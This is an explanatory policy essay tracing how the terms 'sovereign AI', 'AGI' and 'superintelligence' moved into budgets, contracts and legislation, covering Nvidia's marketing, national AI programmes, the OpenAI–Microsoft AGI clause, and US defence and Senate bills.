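The legislators behind the three state laws have since adopted another term, "pacing". In September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). Under this voluntary agreement, the companies would jointly slow the development of more powerful models until safety research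 caught up, and third parties would verify that they were doing so. A joint agreement would answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone and bring back the outside check that Wiener proposed in 2023.

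## How did "sovereign AI" enter national budgets, and does it reduce dependence?

"Sovereign AI" is about who controls the technology, whereas "frontier AI" and "responsible scaling" concern the dangers of powerful models and how their makers should handle them. Governments have used "sovereign AI" more in budgets than in statutes. The term's best-known promoter is Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for advanced AI. But two former British party leaders called for sovereign AI nine months before Nvidia's campaign gained momentum, extending an older argument about cloud computing.

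### From sovereign cloud to sovereign AI

In 2012 the French state invested in two domestic cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, so that sensitive data would not have to be stored on American servers. Neither attracted enough customers, and both lost their independence within a few years, but concern about storing data on American servers persisted. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed how much data American intelligence agencies were getting from American internet companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, then made clear that American authorities can demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even if it stores the data abroad. By 2020, when France and Germany launched Gaia-X, a project to set common standards for European cloud services, politicians were calling the goal "digital sovereignty".

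*Sovereign AI Has Emerged as an Extension from Cloud Sovereignty*, from the market-research firm ABI Research, presents the newer term as a continuation of cloud sovereignty. That is right about the original worry, foreign access to data, but AI added the need for scarce and expensive chips and the concern that a foreign model will reflect its makers' language and values.

On 22 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published *A New National Purpose*, by Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. The report argued that systems like ChatGPT would soon be basic to the whole economy, and that depending entirely on outside suppliers would endanger national security and competitiveness (Blair and Hague, 2023). It called for the government to "develop and procure sovereign general-purpose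 AI systems" for public services, buying the first ones from a consortium of British firms while setting up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. It said ministers might have only a few months to act.

The report also contains the shorter phrase, in a complaint that foreign takeovers were eroding "the UK's sovereign AI capabilities". Two months later, the government gave its new AI taskforce the job of building "sovereign" capabilities.

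### The institute's patron

Larry Ellison, the founder of the American software company Oracle, pays for much of the institute's work. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that his personal foundation has donated or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. The institute's turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, while two other well-known British think tanks had incomes of £4.3 million in 2023–24. Oracle sells cloud services and databases to governments, and had earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022.

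The institute denies advocating for Oracle's commercial interests or for any technology provider. Its chief policy strategist said there was no conflict of interest and that donations were ringfenced. Some former employees disagreed. One said the work felt like "tech sales and tech PR", and two recalled that sections about risks started disappearing from their draft reports.

When Blair and Hague called for sovereign AI in their 2023 report, Ellison was a patron of their publisher, and his company could profit if governments bought more computing. That is a reason to read the report with care, but it does not show that Ellison suggested the idea. Geoghegan and Bulman interviewed 29 current and former staff and do not connect his money with the report.

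The proposal for sovereign AI did not obviously benefit Oracle either, since it favoured British firms and a public laboratory. The health chapter suited the company better. Blair and Hague wanted a single national system for health data instead of the "federated" platform that the National Health Service was about to buy, which would link many separate databases. In 2022 Oracle had bought Cerner, a large supplier of health-records software, and Blair had recorded a video for Oracle praising health data "stored in one place". If Ellison's interests did shape the report, they more likely shaped the health chapter, though Blair may simply agree with him.

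### Nvidia takes up the term

On 17 November 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke by video link to a conference in Paris run by Scaleway, a French cloud company that had just installed a large Nvidia system. Nvidia quotes him as describing a recognition "that every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI".

Four days later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that many countries were "awakening to the need to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure" and called this a multi-billion-dollar opportunity over the next few years, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Huang guessed that almost every major country would have its own AI clouds.

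Kress said on the same call that the United States had just tightened its export controls on advanced chips for China and other markets, including Vietnam and parts of the Middle East. The affected countries had been providing 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which on that quarter's $14.5 billion would be about $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion. She expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss. She did not say that sovereign customers would replace Chinese ones, but the prospect of losing that much revenue every quarter gave Nvidia a strong reason to seek government customers.

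In February 2024 Huang made the same case at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Nvidia's own account (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*), he told delegates that every country needs "to own the production of their own intelligence". He said that building the infrastructure was "not that costly" and "not that hard". Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, replied that his government completely agreed and was already building language models.

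Nvidia later changed the headline of the post on its site to "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". The edit is weak evidence that Nvidia has dropped the term, because the company was still advertising "sovereign" products in October 2026.

Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI suits its business because a country can meet it with imported chips. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, which Lee wrote for the company in early 2024, defines the term as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Most of its examples involve Nvidia's chips. One is Italy's most powerful Nvidia supercomputer of its kind, which would belong to Fastweb, a subsidiary of Swisscom. Italy's sovereign AI would therefore run on American chips owned by a company that the Swiss government controls through its majority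 stake in Swisscom.

### Following the phrase through the news

The fullest attempt to trace the term's spread is *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* (2025), a two-page study by Heesoo Jang, a journalism researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Jang collected all 485 articles in the Nexis Uni news database that contained the phrase "sovereign AI" as of 19 April 2025. The earliest came from WalesOnline on 22 February 2023. The phrase spread from Britain to India, South Korea, Germany, Australia and France, and then to other countries.

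The WalesOnline article appeared the day Blair and Hague published their report, so it was very probably about the report. If so, British politicians, not Nvidia, were the source of the phrase's first appearance in this body of news. Jang nevertheless gives Nvidia a central role in shaping and amplifying the phrase, as the company began to sell to governments as well as businesses.

Jang also found that the coverage celebrated national autonomy but seldom mentioned that the chips, much of the software that manages them, and the licences remained under American control.

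These findings are useful but limited. Jang does not give the number of articles for each country or explain how they were classified, so readers cannot check how large the omission was. A search for an English phrase also misses French officials who wrote of *IA souveraine* and anyone who used a longer form such as "sovereign general-purpose AI". The dates alone cannot show that India's press got the term from Britain's, or that any government got it from the press.

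### What governments have spent

Official programmes followed from 2024. The table gives the main sums, which cover different periods and include some private money.

| Government | Programme | Date | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Approved March 2024 | About ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years |
| Nigeria | A national multilingual model, later called N-ATLAS | Announced April 2024 | About $3.5 million in seed money for the country's wider AI effort |
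| European Union | AI Factories, and larger "gigafactories" | Proposed January 2024; expanded February 2025 | €20 billion for gigafactories, in a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit and its fund | Funded June 2025; fund launched April 2026 | Up to £500 million |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Five teams chosen August 2025 | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) |

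Only Britain and South Korea put "sovereign AI" in the programme's name. India and the EU describe sovereignty as one of their aims.

Nvidia's influence on Britain's Sovereign AI Unit is easy to overstate. In June 2025 Huang told a London audience that Britain was the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure. The linguist Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called the criticism "somewhat self-serving", since any such infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia's chips. The government set aside money for the unit that same week, but its AI Opportunities Action Plan had proposed the unit in January, so Huang's speech cannot have inspired it. The Blair institute, which had called for sovereign AI in 2023, has a closer connection. Geoghegan and Bulman report that one of its employees joined the small team working on the action plan while the institute paid his salary,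 though that does not establish who proposed the unit.

South Korea and Nigeria have interpreted independence differently. South Korea asked the teams in its competition to build their models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped the cloud division of Naver, an internet company, partly because its entry contained a trained component from Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Nigeria and a local company, Awarri, adapted Meta's open model, Llama. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to make a local model start, as Nigeria's did, with an American model that anyone can download.

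ICTworks, a publication on technology in international development, considers scale the weakest point in the case for sovereign AI. It cites forecasts that the four largest American cloud companies would spend $690 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about a thousand times Britain's entire multi-year fund. Mostly for lack of money, no government in the table can match those companies in every part of the technology, so each has to choose which parts to control.

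### Did Brussels take "AI factories" from Nvidia?

Nvidia used the name "AI factories" before the European Commission did. Huang was describing data centres that way by 2022, and on the November 2023 call he told investors that every country was building them. The Commission proposed its own AI Factories two months later. It also had contact with Nvidia's technology through JUPITER, Europe's leading public supercomputer, which was to have about 24,000 of the company's chips.

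But Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School used "AI factory" before Nvidia did, in their 2020 book *Competing in the Age of AI*, for the system of data and software with which a company automates its decisions. Nvidia uses the phrase for a specialised data centre where, as Lee puts it, "data comes in and intelligence comes out", whereas in the EU's regulation it means a public supercomputer together with the services around it, such as training and support for start-ups.

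The Commission may well have taken the name "AI factory" from Nvidia. The timing fits, but two shared words are weak evidence, and no known document confirms this. The shared name helps Nvidia either way, because Europeans now hear the name of its product used for a public service. However, not every European AI factory is an Nvidia customer. Finland's LUMI supercomputer runs on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

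### What the campaign has earned

In May 2024 Kress told investors that Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI had been zero the previous year and might approach the high single-digit billions of dollars in the current one. In February 2026 Nvidia reported more than $30 billion for the year just ended. Meinhardt and colleagues cite roughly $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue.

Nvidia's sovereign category includes sales to private companies, so it does not measure government spending. When Kress introduced the category in 2023, her examples were India's government, three large Indian companies and Scaleway, so most of the customers she named were private. Nvidia decides which sales count as sovereign, and its regular accounts do not separate them. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides data-centre sales for the quarter to October 2026 into $60.1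 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from all other AI clouds, industry and enterprise. Sales to a national AI factory could fall under any of the categories combined in the second figure.

In October 2026 Huang toured France, Britain, Sweden and Germany. *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026) reports that Nvidia was putting about $10 billion into European companies and projects. In London Huang announced stakes in five start-ups, shouting "I am giving you money!" In Germany he urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz to hold back on regulation, arguing that there would be nothing to regulate if the industry did not thrive. At its conference in Berlin, Nvidia presented a "full-stack" sovereign product that combined its chips with its open models.

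Basu attributes the timing to Nvidia's need for new customers. Investors had begun to doubt whether smaller cloud companies, which had borrowed billions to buy its chips, could repay their debts, and they were uneasy that Nvidia was financing companies that then bought its products. Governments are attractive customers in these circumstances because they can treat AI as a national necessity and keep buying when private demand weakens. By the time Nvidia published its next results, on 17 November, Huang had left and Kress was interim chief executive. Revenue had doubled in a year, so there is little sign yet that the company needed governments to rescue it.

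### Who could still switch it off?

Vendors' promises are a poor guide to whether all this spending reduces dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compared the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, using public announcements and press reports up to June 2026. They found 25 countries in which Nvidia had led or supported an AI factory. They counted a site only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory", and left out ordinary clusters of its chips. The figure therefore measures how far the label has spread. It is weak evidence of how much computing each country has, and it may include projects that are still being planned.

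Their institute has received money from four of the five companies, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. Even so, the researchers concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

Suppose a European government wants an AI assistant for hospital doctors. It rents computing power from a domestic company whose system, like the one Scaleway installed in 2023, has 1,016 Nvidia chips in 127 machines and uses Nvidia's licensed software. The government downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and adapts it to the national language using hospital records.

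| Layer | What the country controls | What outsiders can still stop | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The ones already installed, which go on working | Nvidia can refuse to sell more, and Washington can refuse an export licence | When the system has to grow or the chips wear out |
| Data centre | The building, the staff and the power supply | Foreign suppliers can withhold spare parts | After a serious breakdown |
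| Cloud | Who gets an account, and who can see the data | Nvidia can end support and updates for its licensed software | Over months, as faults and security holes accumulate |
| Model | Its own copy, which nobody can recall | The developer can stop publishing new versions | As the model falls behind |
| Legal jurisdiction | Hospital data, under national law | American authorities may demand data if the cloud company has enough business in the United States | At once |

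This is a real gain in control. A foreign government could slow the assistant's improvement and eventually degrade it, but could not easily shut it off immediately, so the country would have time to find another supplier.

If the government chooses an American cloud company instead, the result changes and depends on what the company means by "sovereign cloud". In the lightest version, the American company owns and runs everything and adds technical controls, such as keeping the data inside the country. Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys and revoke its access. The hospital assistant would still stop at once if the company suspended the account. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an admission that such an order is possible. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate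 inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee the United States would never obtain French citizens' data.

A stronger version puts a local company in charge. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of French telecoms and IT companies, does the same with Microsoft's. This makes it much harder for an American court to obtain the data, though the French operators still need software updates from the United States. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from the rest of its network and has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives less legal protection. The strictest option is a system on the customer's own premises with no connection to the provider's global network. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about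 whether every such system is fully isolated.

The choice of model can undo the independence gained through other measures. If the government used one of OpenAI's proprietary models, it could adapt the service to its language but could not inspect or alter the model itself. It would also depend on OpenAI's plans. In 2026 the company shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that was part of Britain's sovereign AI ambitions.

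So the domestic cloud and the open model make the hospital assistant much less dependent on American service companies, but just as dependent on Nvidia as before. If the government bought Nvidia's software and models as well as its chips, that dependence would grow, because engineers would write their programs for Nvidia's system and might have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel later. Any buyer can usefully ask whether a purchase will make it cheaper or more expensive to leave the supplier in five years.

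### The case for partial control

A defender of sovereign AI can accept all of this. No country produces every component of advanced AI, and even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan to make Nvidia's chips. Defining sovereignty as complete independence would make the term useless, because no country has it. Meinhardt and colleagues instead define AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own deliberate decisions about AI, which can increase even while some dependence remains.

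By that definition, several of the programmes have achieved something. Local developers who used to get low priority for American cloud computing now have chips to use. Public records can stay under national law. A model trained on Yoruba or Kazakh may serve people whom the large American companies have little commercial reason to serve well. And a government that can run a reasonably good model on its own machines has more bargaining power with OpenAI or Google, even if it keeps using their models.

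Nvidia supplied a slogan and a product, but governments also had motives that owed little to its marketing. By June 2025 Huang had been promoting sovereign AI in Europe for more than a year, but CTV News reports that the idea gained ground after Donald Trump criticised European leaders and as they grew more wary of American technology companies. The French government was paying for sovereign clouds a decade before Huang used the term "sovereign AI". South Korea and India both have large domestic companies that want public contracts, and a national programme helps governments justify awarding them.

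The defence is weakest when the label implies more control than the government has bought. A minister who announces "sovereign AI" tells voters that the country is in control, when it may have bought only one layer of five. The government may then neglect the other four.

### What the word leaves out

Sovereignty presents foreign control as the problem and domestic infrastructure as the remedy. Several costs are harder to see from that angle.

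One risk is lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier once everything depends on its products. In a 2021 public tender, the government of Rwanda, where the Blair institute has worked for more than 15 years, said that it was paying "a very high cost for support and licensing for Oracle systems" and wanted to move to something affordable. Oracle's databases are not AI, but lock-in works the same way for both. A supplier can sell the first system cheaply and recover the money from a customer who can no longer leave.

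Export controls can also determine whether a sovereign programme goes ahead. American restrictions on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including India, Switzerland and several EU members. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. A government whose national strategy depended on those chips would have had no control over either decision.

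Electricity is another cost, and Huang did not account for it when he said "not that costly" in Dubai. Malay Mail (2025) lists high power prices among the obstacles to new AI data centres in Europe. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about €88 million to its annual bill. A country with expensive power will either pay more than its rivals for the same computing or subsidise it, and households may have to compete with the data centre for supply.

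The most serious omission is a state's power over its own people. Speaking to a minister in Dubai, Huang said, "You own your own data", and then, "Your country owns the data", Zawya reports. The two statements mean the same thing only if the country and its government are one, and for a citizen they can conflict. Moving health or police records from an American company to a national data centre protects them from a foreign government, but may make them easier for the citizen's own government to search. In Ecuador, the telecoms company Telconet uses its Nvidia AI factory for "urban safety", among other things. That could mean better traffic lights or more surveillance, and the word "sovereign" does not distinguish between them.

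OpenAI has had to answer this objection. It presents its programme for foreign governments as a way to spread "democratic AI", but its first major partner abroad for its Stargate data centres was the United Arab Emirates, which the research group Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI replied that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. This may be true, but the sale of a data centre does not require a government to liberalise, and the people whose data goes into the centre have no say in the contract.

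## How did "AGI" pass from a book title into contracts and bills?

"AGI" is the oldest of the four labels, and people still disagree about whether anyone has built it. A researcher first used the term in a warning about war, and companies later made AGI their goal. The term has since appeared in a contract worth billions of dollars and in an American defence act. A related term, "superintelligence", means AI far beyond the best human abilities. Companies are trying to build it, and the term now appears in bills that would ban it.

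### A warning about war, and a book title

In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular manufacturing, the idea of building machines molecule by molecule. He mainly feared factories that could copy themselves and multiply a country's weapons within days, but he thought advanced AI alone could create much the same danger.

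He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They would be able to reason with general knowledge but would not have to be conscious. People could use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

Gubrud argued that people had always limited arms races because they get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars. A fully automated military would not have those limits. Two roughly equal powers would each fear falling behind, build weapons as fast as they could, and be tempted to strike first. He wanted governments to agree on arms control and inspections before such a race began.

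The term spread through a book instead, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book, which was about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

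Goertzel, the main early promoter of "AGI", had considered "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used. He rejected it because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He didn't much like "AGI" either, and he already knew it was hard to define, a problem that later troubled lawyers. He pointed out that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

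The name also annoyed some colleagues. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that made everyone else's research look trivial. She notes that many of those narrow projects later helped advance the field.

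### From a research goal to a company mission

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. OpenAI's launch statement in December 2015 referred to "human-level AI", but OpenAI used Legg's term in its April 2018 charter. The charter states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

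Like Gubrud, OpenAI defined AGI by its ability to replace people at work, but it referred to the whole economy rather than to factories and armies. Clark (2018), OpenAI's witness at a House hearing on 18 April, ended his written testimony with the company's new charter, which contained the definition. This is good evidence that OpenAI promoted the term to legislators, though the defence act that later used it did not adopt OpenAI's definition.

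The charter also promises that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI, if that project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would decide whether the promise applied, since it would judge what AGI is, how close the rival is, and whether the rival is careful enough. The company has not announced that any competitor meets the condition.

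OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that was smarter than most people and still needed constant supervision would meet this description but not the charter's.

### When money depended on the definition

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause that resulted from the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison follows the clause through seven years of announcements.

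OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft, which invested more than $13 billion in the company starting in 2019, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early. It had reason to worry, because the definition in OpenAI's charter is loose enough for lawyers to argue over for years.

A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly used a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a report by *The Information* that Willison quotes. The report was based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

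The $100 billion test protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could not easily claim that its systems were able to earn that much while it was losing money. But the test has little to do with intelligence. A system that cured several diseases and gave the cures away would fail, while one that was extremely good at selling advertisements might pass. It is also unclear when a system would count as AGI. A system that earns $10 billion a year takes ten years to make $100 billion. The reported wording could mean that it becomes AGI in the first year, when it has the ability, or in the tenth, when it has proved it.

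In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep receiving a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft also received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and kept its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that counted as AGI. It gained the right to pursue AGI independently, which the earlier terms had forbidden, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

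The panel made an early declaration less likely to succeed, but OpenAI would still have saved money by reaching AGI. The amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April removed this incentive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. That is the natural reading, but the companies have not published the contract.

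| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The announcement gave no test | OpenAI | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to make about $100 billion in total profit | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract, which the companies did not publish | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Payments to Microsoft and its exclusive rights would end |
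| April 2026 | No test mentioned | Nobody | Nothing; payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 |

The two companies had strong reasons to define AGI and ample legal help, but they needed a firm rule and ended up using calendar dates instead. American legislators had faced a similar problem with "frontier" and had also chosen something they could count, a threshold of 10^26 operations.

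### A race, a committee and a United Nations panel

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The programme, which was the commission's leading recommendation, would offer multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

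The two halves of this definition do not match, because a system as good as an ordinary person at everything would meet the first and fail the second. Congress therefore could not have used the definition to tell when the project had succeeded. The recommendation bound nobody, but it proposed as policy the kind of race between great powers that Gubrud had described as a danger when he first used the term.

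The first of these official uses to become law did so under a more cautious name. The U.S. Senate's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense* (2025), dated 31 July, would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress included the idea in the annual defence act that December but renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, as shown in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

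The committee's members include the deputy secretary of defence and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how people could override such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year.

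Section 1535 uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, although it defines "innovation ecosystem". The omission matters less than it would in a law with penalties, because the committee's job is to make plans, but its members could be planning for very different things. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human abilities. An officer who took that view would expect AGI much later than one who took it to mean a machine that could do ordinary office work.

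So American federal law has adopted the term "AGI" without codifying it. The act would lose little if Congress deleted the term, because the committee would still have to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Officials can make that comparison without agreeing on what AGI is.

At the United Nations, the term has mostly stayed in advisory papers. In 2025 an expert panel wrote a report on AGI for a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. The panel recommended a special session of the Assembly, an international observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, and work on a convention and a possible UN agency. That August, the Assembly set up its own scientific panel on the broader subject of artificial intelligence.

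### Who gained, and what the term obscured

OpenAI gained most clearly, because for years it could use the contract's definition of AGI as leverage over its largest investor. The term also helped companies raise money. In 2019 OpenAI said its research required "a lot of capital for computational power", and a mission to build machines that outperform people at most work made such spending easier to justify. Investors later backed the next label, "superintelligence", too. By March 2025 they valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $30 billion, before it had a product on sale.

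State support is harder to measure. The commission's proposal would have sent public money to the leading companies, but it was only a recommendation and provided no funding. The defence act pays for planning but does not guarantee anyone a contract to build AGI.

The AI Now Institute made the broadest case against the term in 2025. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it takes priority over everything else. It cited Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that people would not solve climate change by themselves, but AGI might. The institute replied that climate policy also needs political will and international cooperation, which AGI would not supply. It added that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to explain how their fixes would work.

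It also argued that talk of an approaching AGI gave governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. An official who expects AGI to transform the whole state in two years may see little point in regulating a flawed benefits system. Experiments have begun to test whether such talk distracts people from present harms.

The institute compared the 2024 proposal to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on general advances in AI, partly for military use and partly out of fear of Japan, and the programme failed to meet its goals. The motives were similar, but the technology is now far more capable, so the programme's failure is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible.

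Some of AI Now's technical case is out of date for the same reason. It relied partly on a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also described the models of the time as shallow. Models have improved so quickly since then that neither point is a safe basis for policy.

Its complaint about tests has held up better. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* says there is still "no universally accepted test", which makes claims hard to verify. A company can announce that AGI is close without saying what result would prove it wrong. In Scientific American, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and describes AGI as little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that no general intelligence exists, even in people, because different abilities work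 against each other. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly.

Who will own and control AGI is an even more serious question, and people debating when it will arrive can easily overlook it. In its charter, OpenAI promised to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit. The promise is generous, but it assumes that a company may hold such influence and decide what benefits everyone. Neither the charter's definition of AGI nor the profit test gave the public any part in that decision.

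The best reply to these criticisms is that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build machines that can do most human work, and they have made rapid progress. Even critics who call "AGI" a slogan need a name for what the companies are attempting. A government that waited for an agreed test might start to prepare only after the systems had arrived. *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, defends the Pentagon committee on these grounds, arguing that the government needs to plan now for future risks.

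That reply justifies using a loose term to begin planning, as the defence act does, but not to allocate money or punish people. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it was "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fitted every definition of AGI.

### Why company leaders began to avoid it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an October 2024 essay that he disliked the term "AGI", which he thought had gathered too much hype and science fiction, and preferred "powerful AI". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that companies' claims to have reached AGI were meaningless and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%.

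In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. But in August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He had already said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a single moment, because people would not agree on the month or even the year it arrived.

OpenAI's official language then moved away from "AGI". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, uses the term twice, compared with twelve times in the much shorter 2018 charter. The headline of heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the change as less AGI and more about power. Altman warned against a future in which a few companies control "superintelligence" and said he wanted to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He did not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was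 close to AGI, and instead wrote that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

The leaders' own explanation is that the term is too vague, but it was just as vague in 2018. The technology had changed since then. "AGI" worked well as the name of a distant goal. As models came to outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, it became harder to say what would count as reaching that goal, and a company that claimed to have reached it would face awkward questions about what its models still could not do.

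OpenAI also had a contractual reason to be careful with the term "AGI", at least until April 2026. The new principles appeared one day before the new Microsoft terms. The timing may be a coincidence, and nobody has published evidence that one led to the other. But the new terms left OpenAI little financial reason to argue about what AGI meant.

"Superintelligence" was the most common replacement for "AGI". Meta named a new laboratory after it in June 2025 and promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft formed a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence" that November, within two weeks of gaining the right to work on AGI independently. There is no better test for superintelligence than for AGI. The new word moves the goal further away, which helps a company that must keep raising money after its models have matched people at a great deal of work. It also has a disadvantage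 for the companies, because their opponents had used it for years to describe what they feared most.

### Bills against superintelligence

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the word in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which he introduced that September. The bill describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (a model's trained parameters) on request. A company that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

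The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence" or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". The companies had used AGI to argue for investment in their work, while Hawley's bill treated superintelligence, an even more powerful form of AI, as a possible reason for a state takeover.

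Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went further in March 2026, when he published a draft bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres. Its findings quote a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The quotation makes it unusually clear that Sanders took the wording from critics of AI companies' plans.

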